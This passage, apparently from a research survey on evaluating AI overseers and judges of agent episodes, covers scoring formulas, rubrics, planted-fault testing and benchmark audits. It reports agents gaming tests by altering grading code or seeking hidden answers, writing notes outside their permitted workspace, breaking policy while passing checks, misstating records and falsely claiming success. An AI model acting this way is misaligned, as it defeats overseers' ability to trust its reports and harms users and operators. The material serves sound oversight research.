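Researchers who know $e$ can recover $a$ from the measured agreement $m$, since $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. This works if the overseer is equally accurate on true successes and true failures, or if the checker is wrong equally often on both. The same formula can correct an agent's measured success rate, but only if the checker is wrong equally often on both. Zhu and colleagues give a similar formula for agents' scores that instead assumes the checker is wrong equally often among the episodes it accepted and those it rejected. In their example, BIRD, a test of writing database queries, 11.65% of the reference answers are wrong. An agent with a measured score of 70% would have a true score of about 76% under the first formula and 65% under theirs.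 Gan and colleagues' results suggest that real checkers can be wrong more often on true successes than on true failures, or the reverse, so checking the labels directly is safer than using a formula.

### Errors that overseer and checker share

The independence assumption often fails as well. A checker that reads the agent's summary, like ComtradeBench's original scorer, accepts invented records, and an overseer who sees only that summary would make the same error because both rely on the same evidence. If the answer grader and the judge are built on the same model, they could also have the same trouble with arithmetic.

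If $c$ is the share of episodes on which both are wrong, the agreement is

$$\text{agreement} = a - e + 2c$$

If the overseer's errors are independent of the checker's, $c$ is $(1-a)e$, which gives the earlier formula. Once the overseer shares more than half of the checker's errors, $2c$ is larger than $e$ and the measured agreement exceeds the overseer's true accuracy. For example, a second overseer might be right only 85% of the time but make every error that the checker makes. With $e$ at 10%, its measured agreement is 0.85 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.95. It would score 9 points higher than the first overseer, whose true accuracy is 95%, despite being 10 points less accurate.

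High agreement between two automatic checkers is weak evidence that either is right, because they will also agree if they use the same wrong reference answer. *TimeWarp*'s checkers agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of a set of episodes, which shows that the checkers interpret answers much as the judge does.

### Settling disagreements by hand

When the overseer and the checker disagree, one of them is wrong, and a person with the full record can usually find out which. In the example with independent errors, they disagree on 28 of 200 episodes. The checker is wrong on 19 of these and the overseer on 9. Both are wrong on one other episode, so the overseer makes 10 errors in total, and counting every disagreement as an overseer error would give about three times that number. Correcting the 19 labels raises the overseer's measured accuracy from 86% to 95.5%. Its true accuracy is 95%, because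 the episode on which both are wrong is still counted as correct.

Reviewing only the disagreements has the same one-sided bias as reviewing only the failures, because it can raise the overseer's score but never lower it. It also misses the errors that the overseer and the checker share. The overseer who copies all of the checker's mistakes disagrees with it on only 10 of 200 episodes, and the checker is right in all 10. The 20 shared errors are among the 190 agreements, which this review skips. Researchers need to check a random sample of the agreements too. A sample of 50 would turn up about five of these errors. If it turned up none, the error rate among the agreements could still be as high as 7%.

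Adjudicators can also be swayed. The judge's reasoning may have influenced Rosset and colleagues' annotators, for example. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers form their own judgment from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. Gan and colleagues' ranking of evidence suits agent episodes well, provided that the adjudicators don't know whether a verdict came from the overseer or the checker.

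## Partial success, several valid end states and unintended means

People with the full record can settle a disagreement between an overseer and a checker only if the task makes clear what counts as success, and often it doesn't. Suppose a customer asks the support agent to refund an order for a $54 kettle and a $46 toaster. In each episode below, two careful reviewers with the complete log could still disagree about the verdict.

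| What the log shows | What remains open | Usual device |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded the kettle but not the toaster | Whether half a refund is a failure | Partial credit |
| The agent gave 100 dollars in store credit, which the shop's policy allows as an alternative to a card refund | Whether credit counts if the stored answer is a card refund | A set of accepted end states |
| The agent refunded 100 dollars without the required eligibility check | Whether a correct result excuses a skipped rule | Separate verdicts on process and outcome |
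| The agent refunded 100 dollars and also changed the address on another order | Whether damage elsewhere cancels the success | Conditions on what must not change |

### Partial credit

A *rubric* splits a task into criteria and gives each a maximum number of points. Some criteria are *milestones*, meaning intermediate states such as having opened the right order. Rosset and colleagues compute an episode's score as

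$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{max}_i}$$

where $A$ is the set of criteria that apply to the episode. They count a score of at least 0.8 as a success. Here are two plausible rubrics for the refund, with the scores they give to two of the episodes:

| Criterion | Points in rubric 1 | Points in rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right order | 1 | 2 |
| Check eligibility | 2 | 3 |
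| Refund the kettle | 3 | 2 |
| Refund the toaster | 3 | 2 |
| Tell the customer the amount refunded | 1 | 1 |
| Score if the agent refunds only the kettle | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Score if the agent skips the eligibility check | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Under rubric 1, the refund without an eligibility check passes and the half refund fails, while under rubric 2 both results are reversed. Someone has to decide how much weight each step gets, because that can't be determined from the log.

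*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights each check by its difficulty for the agents in the study, so the weights reflect that group of models. It tested 18 combinations of model and command-line tool on 12 infrastructure repairs and deployments, such as recovering a crashed database node. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, had a mean score of 89.2% but a perfect score in only 28 of 36 episodes. It scored at least half in 33. An overseer tested on these episodes would therefore face eight failures if success requires a perfect score, or three if half is enough.

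A rubric can also contain the wrong criteria, whatever their weights. Rosset and colleagues describe a task to find a concert on one site and songs by its performers on another. An early rubric, written by a model, also demanded ticket prices and links, which the user had not requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without those criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The researchers now have the model write the rubric before it sees the episode, because a model that writes and scores in one step tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did.

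Grading can also penalize a single mistake several times. To avoid this, Rosset and colleagues judge each criterion by what the agent knew at that step. One agent was asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name. It picked the wrong singer but correctly looked up that singer's net worth, so it lost points only for the wrong name.

An average can hide a serious failure if the other scores are high. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model score the episode against each group of rules. The total is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any critical group. If eligibility were a critical group for the refund, skipping the check would limit the total to that group's low score. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their groups overlap,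 so AgentPex may penalize one mistake twice.

### Accepted end states and protected records

For store credit, the checker needs more than one right answer. Let $D$ be the state difference between the first and last snapshots. Let $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ be the accepted sets of required changes, here a 100-dollar card refund or 100 dollars of credit. Let $P$ be changes that do no harm, such as a new entry in the access log. The checker accepts the episode if, for some $k$,

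$$R_k \subseteq D \subseteq R_k \cup P$$

The left half of the condition requires the agent to have done one of the accepted things in full, and the right half requires it to have changed nothing else that matters. An agent fails the right half if it altered another order's address or paid the customer twice, once to the card and once in credit. A simpler query that looks for a refund *or* a credit would accept the double payment.

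The designer still has to think of every acceptable result. Some studies avoid this problem by building tasks with only one, as Chung and colleagues do by generating each test website so that exactly one item satisfies the instruction. This suits tasks such as finding a bag under 300 dollars, but many real requests have several good answers. Gao and colleagues have proposed, but not yet built, tasks that involve redesigning a network after a failure. They plan to replay the workload that caused the failure and test whether the new system can handle it, so that different designs can pass.

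When the right action depends on the circumstances, a rubric can include *conditional criteria*. For example, if the policy allows credit only when the customer's card has expired, the criterion "give credit" applies only in that case. When a criterion doesn't apply, Rosset and colleagues leave it out of both sums in the formula.

Rubric writers can't list everything an agent might break, so Rosset and colleagues run a separate check for side effects on each finished episode. In one episode, the user wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. Such a side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, and it lowers the process score in proportion to the harm.

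In one *InfraBench* task, based on an incident at a university computing center, a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry, which blocked its users. Some agents fixed the mismatch but made another server unreachable. Others restored service but left the incident marked as open. Of the 54 checks for whether the incident was closed, only one passed. Across all tasks, agents passed 91.5% of checks on the immediate repair, 80.9% of checks on whether it would last and 38.9% of checks on cleanup, though only two tasks had cleanup checks.

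### Process and outcome as separate verdicts

Rosset and colleagues give every episode two labels. The *outcome* label is a yes or no, judged from the end state, on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume such a user cares about the main intent and forgives small things, such as $5.95 rounded to $6, but not invented facts or unrequested purchases. The *process* label is the rubric score, which measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task given the conditions it encountered.

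The process and outcome labels are meant to differ when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. Rosset and colleagues list CAPTCHAs, login pages for which the agent has no password, discontinued products, sold-out dates and searches with no matching results. An agent that clearly reports such an obstacle gets full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user didn't get what they wanted. If the agent finds another source and delivers a correct result, both labels are successes. Agents lose process points for avoidable mistakes, such as picking the wrong product, making up information or giving up after one try.

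If a support agent can't issue a refund because the payment system is down, and it tells the customer so, it passes on process but fails on outcome. If it instead replies "refund issued", it loses process points as well.

Choosing between process and outcome labels can change the results a lot. On 597 GPT-5 episodes from WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' automated verifier passed 63.5% on process and 39.9% on outcome. Obstacles explain some of the gap. The 0.8 threshold for passing on process may explain some too, because one wrong figure can make an answer fail on outcome while lowering its process score by only a few points.

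People also find process harder to judge than outcome. Two annotators agreed on the process for 72.8% of episodes (kappa 0.45) and on the outcome for 79.6%.

These labels don't fully resolve the case of the skipped eligibility check. The reasonable user is the person who set the task, and a customer who got 100 dollars back would say the task is done. The shop might disagree, because the agent broke its rule. A help desk therefore also needs a verdict on whether the agent followed the shop's rules.

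### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call an episode a *corrupt success* if it passes the benchmark's check but breaks a rule on the way. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then judged each episode with access to the policy, the benchmark's answer for the task and the whole transcript. A pass counted only if the agent also met six conditions. It had to:

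- act within the policy;
- describe the policy correctly;
- do what it said it had done;
- report data as the tools returned it;
- respect the customer's stated wishes;
- answer the customer's questions.

| Agent | Retail: passed | Retail: passed and met all six | Airline: passed | Airline: passed and met all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
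| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. Mistral passed more retail tasks than Kimi, but fewer when a pass also required following the rules.

The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline episodes that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124 of them. They also confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings. For two kinds of error, they automatically checked whether the agent had taken any action that wasn't on the benchmark's expected list. This check agreed with the judge about 90% of the time, but it is weak evidence because it could also flag a harmless extra lookup.

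Like the WebArena review, these checks cover only violations that the judge reported. If one flagged episode in ten were a false alarm, the range would still be about 24% to 70%, and missed violations would raise it. GPT-5 also judged its own episodes, and the GPT-5 agent had the lowest rate of corrupt success. Judging the same episodes with another company's model would show whether that is a coincidence.

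The percentages also treat all violations alike, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. In one serious case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still called the customer a Gold member in its summary when it passed the case to a human colleague. The benchmark counted this as a success because the agent had changed nothing in the database. Another agent broke a condition when it said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that passengers may change cabin class.

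Sharma and colleagues found an even higher rate in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 (83%) of its 58 episodes with a perfect reward. Its most frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which need not affect the result. In contrast, o4-mini changed accounts seven times without first verifying the customer's identity. The corrupt-success rate therefore depends heavily on which rules are counted. Sharma and colleagues also ask whether some rule-breaking is a fault, as when an agent does simple arithmetic correctly without the calculator it was told to use.

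### The dispute over strict end states

Scoring against a strict end state can reject good work, although corrupt successes are an argument for stricter scoring. Cao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. The agent correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance. It then offered a new booking for $186, as the airline's rules allow, and the customer accepted.

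The acceptance message also contained the marker that ends the simulation, so the agent could not make the booking. The database stayed unchanged and the benchmark recorded a success. If the booking had gone through, the benchmark would have recorded a failure, because it compared the whole database with one in which nothing changed. The agent would still have met the task's written conditions, which were that it must not cancel or change the old reservation.

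People sometimes disagree about whether a route is valid. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wanted to change a basic economy flight. The benchmark expected a refusal, so it scored Claude Opus 4.5 as failing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model explains that the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows a change of cabin class, so the model upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight. Anthropic argues that this was a better solution for the user. An airline could answer that its rule exists to prevent such changes. A checker that accepted every result the customer liked would also accept refunds to ineligible customers.

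The disagreement is about whether a rule's wording or its purpose defines success. Task designers can settle this, but it can't be determined from a log. When Anthropic stated in the policy that no path to a modification was allowed, the model stopped using the loophole. This suggests that unclear instructions caused the behavior. Rewriting them is a better fix than loosening the checker, though it doesn't help with episodes that researchers have already collected.

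### Exploits, ambiguous shortcuts and false claims

An agent may also score well by a route nobody intended, and researchers then have to decide whether it cheated. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, had to decide this for 2,912 episodes of long engineering work, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Fourteen models attempted each of 26 tasks eight times. Language models read every episode, and people checked each finding that counted.

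An episode contains an *exploit attempt* if the agent's commands show it pursuing the score without doing the intended work, for example by altering the grading code or searching for hidden answers. Failed and reversed attempts count. The agent's stated reasoning can support this finding but is never required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Cole and colleagues separately record ambiguous gaming of the task's wording, searches for the benchmark itself and false claims of success. Reusing public methods and code is allowed.

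They found exploit attempts in 38 episodes (1.3%). In the ten least clear-cut, a program that was supposed to rebuild parts from drawings reused the geometry of public examples. Without these ten, the rate is 1.0%. Another 11 borderline cases, such as taking measurements with an edited copy of a checker, are in the released data but not in the count. Including them would raise the rate to 1.7% if each came from a different episode. Readers can apply a stricter or looser definition because the unclear cases are listed.

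Eight attempts had earned points, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which changed no model's rank. In two of the eight, the agent had kept notes outside the permitted workspace. It is unknown how much the notes helped, so those two zeros penalize rule-breaking more than a measured advantage. The audit was also one-sided, so it probably missed some exploits.

### Ambiguous episodes in an oversight experiment

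Researchers can resolve many disputed episodes by asking the overseer several narrow questions instead of one broad one. For the refund, they could ask whether the customer received the full sum, whether the agent checked eligibility first, and whether anything else changed. The correct answers are all in the log. An overseer asked only whether the agent "succeeded" may accept a refund made without an eligibility check because it understood the question differently, and the researchers would record this as a mistake.

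Some episodes will stay ambiguous. Rosset and colleagues' annotators initially disagreed about the outcome of 22 of 106 episodes, about a fifth. Suppose that 200 refund episodes include 100 clear successes, 60 clear failures and 40 ambiguous episodes. The overseer correctly judges 90% of the clear successes and 90% of the clear failures. It accepts 16 of the ambiguous episodes and rejects 24.

| Treatment of the 40 ambiguous episodes | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
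|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Count them as failures | 84% | 22% | 10% |
| Count them as successes | 80% | 10% | 24% |

Dropping the ambiguous episodes gives the highest accuracy in this example, and it favors the overseer in other cases too. Each verdict on an ambiguous episode is correct under exactly one of the two labels, so the accuracies under those labels always average 82% here, however the overseer votes on the ambiguous episodes. An overseer that is right on more than half of the clear episodes therefore always scores higher when researchers drop the ambiguous ones than it does on average across the two labels.

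Dropping tasks can also remove a large share of the material. Princeton University's agent leaderboard includes a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks, which keeps only 26 of the original 50, according to its *Benchmark* page. Some of the others had wrong answers, which is a good reason to remove them, but some were merely ambiguous, and an overseer in real use would still meet ambiguous requests.

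Whether ambiguous episodes count as successes or failures can decide which overseer looks better. Suppose 40 of 200 episodes are ambiguous. A strict overseer rejects all 40, a lenient one accepts all 40, and both are right on 90% of the clear episodes. If ambiguous episodes count as failures, the strict overseer scores 92% and the lenient one 72%. If they count as successes, the scores swap. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on the clear episodes, the share of episodes they labeled ambiguous, and overall accuracy with the ambiguous episodes counted each way. They should also assign the "ambiguous" label by a written rule before they see the overseers' verdicts, or they could excuse an overseer's mistakes by calling the episodes unclear.

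A separate label also lets the overseer answer "undecided", but this makes accuracy easy to inflate. The overseer in the example makes 16 mistakes on the 160 clear episodes. If it answered "undecided" on 20 of them, including 12 of those it got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 140 would rise from 90% to 97%. The share of clear episodes that it judged, here 88%, therefore has to appear next to the accuracy.

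Leaving an episode undecided can also reward the agent. In *InfraBench*, an agent can damage a system so badly that the checker can't run. Gao and colleagues give such an episode zero, because excusing it would let an agent escape a bad score by breaking its environment. If the environment fails before the agent starts work, they run the episode again.

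## Planting errors and hidden facts to create known answers

Researchers can avoid many ambiguous episodes by creating the failures themselves. They start with an episode they know is correct, change one thing, record the change and test whether the overseer notices. The faulty episode has an exact label, including the step where it went wrong, and researchers can compare it with the original.

### An idea from software testing

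Programmers have long tested their tests in this way. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change, and runs the program's tests on these *mutants*. Suppose a shop's software accepts returns up to and including day 30. One mutant might accept them only up to day 29. The tests will detect this mutant only if one of them tries a return on day 30. The share of mutants detected is a measure of how thorough the tests are.

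The method relies on small artificial faults standing in for real ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) gave a reason to expect this in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. They observed that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones, and called this the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues also assumed that a competent programmer's faulty program is close to a correct one.

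In an oversight experiment, a recorded episode takes the place of the program, and the overseer takes the place of the tests.

### A scripted refund desk

Mohammadi's trajectory-judge applies the method to a simulated refund desk, where the agent has seven tools for looking up the customer, the order and the returns policy, checking eligibility, issuing a refund, escalating the case and replying. In two of the six kinds of case, the customer is due a refund, in full or minus a restocking fee. The agent should escalate the other four, in which the returns window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it.

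The main experiment uses a fixed script instead of a model. The script, which testers call an *oracle*, follows the shop's written procedure in order. For every generated case, an automated test confirms that the script breaks no rule and ends with the right refund or escalation. The environment's refund tool deliberately pays out even if nobody has checked eligibility, because otherwise no episode could skip the check and still end with the right refund.

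The program that edits this script plants each of these six faults 50 times:

| Planted fault | The change | Right refund or escalation? | Reply changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product number that doesn't exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Only if the full price is due | No |
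| Ignored result | Refunds the full price although the check authorized less | No | No |
| Early stop | Stops before the refund or escalation and sends a holding message | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Mohammadi calls a fault *silent* if the case still ends with the right refund or escalation, and *loud* if it doesn't. Besides the 100 clean episodes, there are 175 with silent faults and 125 with loud ones. Even a loud fault may be invisible to the customer. In 75 of the loud episodes, the shop pays the wrong amount but the reply is identical to the one in the clean episode.

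The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024, used in two configurations. The *reply-only judge* read the customer's request and the agent's reply, and assessed whether the reply resolved the request. The *step-checking judge* read the whole trajectory and was instructed to check each step against the procedure.

### Recall and paired discrimination

*Recall* is the share of faulty episodes that a judge flags. The reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, but it can't have detected any of them, because it received the same text for each faulty episode as for the clean one.

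The judge was flagging replies that it would have flagged without the planted error. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 clean cases in which the shop had already paid. It flagged none of the other 50 clean cases. Recall was highest for the skipped check (74%) and the ignored result (76%) because the program can plant them only where a refund is due, and the judge often flagged clean replies in those cases. The program plants the wrong tool and the invented argument in every kind of case, and recall for each was 34%.

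Mohammadi's remedy is *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty episodes a judge flags minus the share it flags of the clean episodes they came from:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - c_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $f_i$ is 1 if the judge flags the faulty episode in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_i$ is the same for the clean episode. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything, or flags at random, scores about 0. For the invented promise, the reply-only judge flagged only the faulty episode in 10 of 50 pairs and only the clean one in 2. Its Δ was therefore (10 − 2) / 50 = 0.16, although its recall was 50%.

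| Planted fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

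Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later with a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four faults absent from the reply fell to between 20% and 26%, although the model and its input were the same. Δ was zero in both runs.

Reporting silent and loud faults separately doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge had a recall of 84% on loud faults and 45% on silent ones, but these figures overstate how often it could tell that the customer got the wrong result. Of its 105 flags on loud faults, 55 were on episodes with an unchanged reply. After pairing, it scored 0.39 on loud faults and 0.05 on silent ones, and both scores came entirely from the early stops and the invented promises.

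Recall is even more misleading for the smallest judge in the study, Llama 3.1 8B. With the step-checking instructions, it flagged 397 of the 400 episodes, including every clean one, so its recall was 99% but its Δ was −0.01. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty episodes it flagged, which shows that it could often find the faulty step but couldn't tell when no step was wrong.

Paired discrimination (Δ) must be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of clean episodes a judge flags. A judge that flags 90% of the faulty episodes and 40% of the clean ones has a Δ of 0.5, and so does a judge that flags 50% of the faulty ones and none of the clean ones. The first would overwhelm a help desk with false alarms if faults were rare, while the second would miss half the faults.

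Other groups now score judges in the same way. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses 637 pairs, each with a faulty and a clean version of the same episode. Its 13 families of fault include false claims, shortcuts that exploit the scoring, and records that don't match the environment state. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses paired discrimination as its main measure for judges of agents that work with electronic health records. It also tests whether judges notice a wrongly reported value more often when they can see what the records system returned.

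### What the step-checking judge missed

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean episodes. Access to every step and the instructions to check them both contributed. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it only about the reply, its Δ on these faults was 0.69. It still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools.

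The judge was much worse at checking the reply against the steps, catching only 9 of the 50 invented promises. One reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also canceled a subscription linked to the order, though no subscription appeared in the episode. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported a clean episode with a confidence of 0.92. In 39 of its 41 misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the reply, and in at least 11 it named the invented content and accepted it.

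A majority vote over three attempts tripled the cost and did not help. It caught 8 of the 50 promises, and in 32 of the 42 it missed, none of the three attempts had flagged the episode.

The 50 promises are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the program draws them from only four sentences. The judge flagged the sentence about a 10-euro apology voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 episodes. The judge's Δ of 0.18 therefore depends mostly on how often the program picked the voucher sentence, and a different set of sentences could give a very different figure.

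Better models may not share this weakness. The results come from two small 2024 models on one simulated refund desk, so they are weak evidence about what current frontier models would miss. The exception is the zero Δ on unchanged replies, which any judge that sees only the reply would also produce.

### Editing a record, a live run or the environment

Editing only the written record takes less work than replaying each edited episode. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) takes a good answer or trajectory, damages a copy and asks a judge which of the two is better. The original is always the right choice. The nine kinds of damage to trajectories include changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist and cutting the record off halfway. Another pads the record with repeated steps to catch judges that prefer longer trajectories.

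The label is correct only if the damage makes the trajectory worse. Deleting an unnecessary intermediate step may improve it. Edits can also leave cues that a judge could notice without understanding the task. For example, the city in a weather lookup might become "siraP" while the next line still gives normal weather for Paris.

KC's reported results cover only text answers, with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model as the judge and ten original answers per language. The judge preferred the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 48% of the pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders is also a useful precaution when judging trajectories, but the results can't show how well a judge would detect a damaged trajectory.

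Researchers can also plant a fault while an agent is working. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts the first tool call of an episode and replaces one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or another patient's identifier. The agent sees the result of the altered call and continues on its own, so one mistake can lead to others, as it might in real use. Because the agent may notice the odd result and recover, researchers know exactly what was changed but have to check the final state to learn the outcome. An overseer also needs clear instructions on whether to blame the agent for a call it didn't make.

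*Aegis* (2025) uses a language model to plant errors in successful runs by teams of agents. The model either alters what an agent reads before it acts or replaces a correct action with a faulty one, and the label lists the errors the model intended to plant. If an agent then made an unplanned error, the label would omit it, and a judge that pointed to it would seem to be wrong.

A planted fact is something in the environment that the agent has to discover, whereas the planted fault in the refund examples is something the agent did. Srivastava's construction-finance benchmark includes planted facts in the form of registered conflicts between applications, and about half of its task specifications contain one of 38 planted complications. In one task, a bank asks the company about checks that don't match its list of issued checks. The agent should approve a check if the only difference is a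 shortened name, and return one that the company never issued. In another, a vendor's insurance certificate has expired, and the agent should put a hold on payments to that vendor and change nothing else.

The experimenter knows the right decision for each check before the episode starts. They could then show an overseer only the agent's summary, "all exceptions resolved", and ask, for example, whether the agent approved a check that the company never issued. Srivastava has used the planted facts to test agents but not overseers. Unlike an edited record, a planted fact doesn't determine what the agent will do, so the success checker still has to establish the outcome.

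### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults need no separate labeling, and running Mohammadi's five judges took only about five hours in total on one workstation. The main objection, which software testers have argued about for decades, is that agents may fail in ways the planted faults don't represent.

Early evidence favored mutants over handwritten faults as substitutes for real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared the share of mutants and the share of known faults that each of thousands of random test suites detected. On a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults, the two shares were similar. Faults that experienced engineers had written by hand, trying to make them realistic, were harder to detect than the real ones. However, the handwritten faults were in seven other, much smaller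 programs, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the tests with and without the one that exposes it, and counted the fault as coupled to the mutants if adding that test also detected more mutants. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled. Another 32 faults would need stronger or new kinds of mutation, such as swapping two arguments of the same type. No obvious mutation would work for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults.

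Just and colleagues also found that test suites that detected more mutants tended to detect more real faults, even when the amount of code they ran was held constant. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger suites detect more mutants and more real faults. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlation was weak, and fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. The suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

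In oversight, the rough equivalent of test suite size is how readily a judge flags episodes. A stricter judge will flag more planted faults and more natural failures, so its recall on both could rise even if it can't tell good work from bad. Paired discrimination removes this effect for planted faults, but natural failures are harder because they don't come with a clean version to compare against.

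In a small check, Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases itself. The rule-based checker found faults in 13 episodes, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The 7 it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the planted version always sends a holding message. The judge also flagged 4 of the other 47 episodes, although it had flagged none of the scripted clean ones. Each of the 4 contained a repeated call, which the script never makes.

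The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty episodes, but also 18 of the other 47. Its two flag rates differ by 46 percentage points, compared with 38 for the step-checking judge, so the step-checking judge lost the large advantage it had on planted faults. This doesn't show that the reply-only judge is better, because 10 of the 13 failures were cases in which the shop had already paid, and the reply-only judge often flagged clean replies in those cases. The sample is also tiny, the same model played the agent and the judge, and the checker can't detect wrong tools or invented promises.

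A program can also fit planted faults too closely. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that requires the tools to appear in the script's exact order. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on the clean scripted episodes, but it flagged 27 of the 47 agent episodes that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent escalated more than once or without an eligibility check. The rule accepted only the script's way of handling a case, though other ways are also acceptable.

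The unchanged replies are unrealistic as well. In the 75 loud episodes with an unchanged reply, the agent tells the customer the authorized amount after refunding a larger one. When the model played the agent, it stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A judge that sees the steps could catch a planted fault by noticing that the reply contradicts the refund. The contradiction probably mattered little here, since the judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply also flagged all 25 skipped checks in which the amounts matched.

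Real failures also occur in different proportions from planted ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces where faults began in agents' own failed runs. The largest class, 42%, was wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup the agent never made or giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path. Mohammadi's planted faults include both an invented argument, which the step-checking judge always caught, and an invented promise, which it usually missed, so its performance on real fabrications would depend heavily on how many were of each kind.

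Planted errors can be modeled on real ones. *CORRECT* (2025) collects successful runs by teams of agents and a smaller set of failed runs in which people have marked the errors. It matches each successful run with the most similar failed run and uses that failure as a pattern for the planted error. The planted errors can therefore include only the kinds of failure that appear in the marked set.

Researchers can also directly measure how closely planted errors resemble real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) does this for multiplication. The researchers took 100 solutions with a calculation error, cut each off just before the mistake, and had their error generator propose 10,000 faulty next steps. Nearly all the models' own errors appeared among the proposals, and many appeared often. Training on the planted errors still failed to teach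 the models to correct themselves, so a close match doesn't guarantee that planted errors will have the same effect as real ones. The test would be harder to run on agents, because a faulty step in a refund case can take many more forms than a wrong digit.

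## Agents' claims of completion compared with the logged state

Mohammadi's invented promises test whether a judge notices a planted false statement, but agents also make false statements on their own. The most important kind is a *false success*, in which an agent reports that a task is done when the logged state shows that it is not. To count false successes, researchers need a rule for deciding which statements are claims of completion, and a way to determine the outcome without relying on the agent's words.

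### False success in customer service and everyday apps

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 episodes from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. They cover eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on airline, retail and telecom help desks. The benchmark had scored 1,730 of them as failures. Advani sorted the failures by matching the agent's last message against two lists of text patterns. The first list covers claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "refund of $54", and the second covers admissions and handoffs, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failed episode counted as a false success if the message matched only the first list, as an admitted failure if it matched only the second, and as unclear if it matched both or neither.

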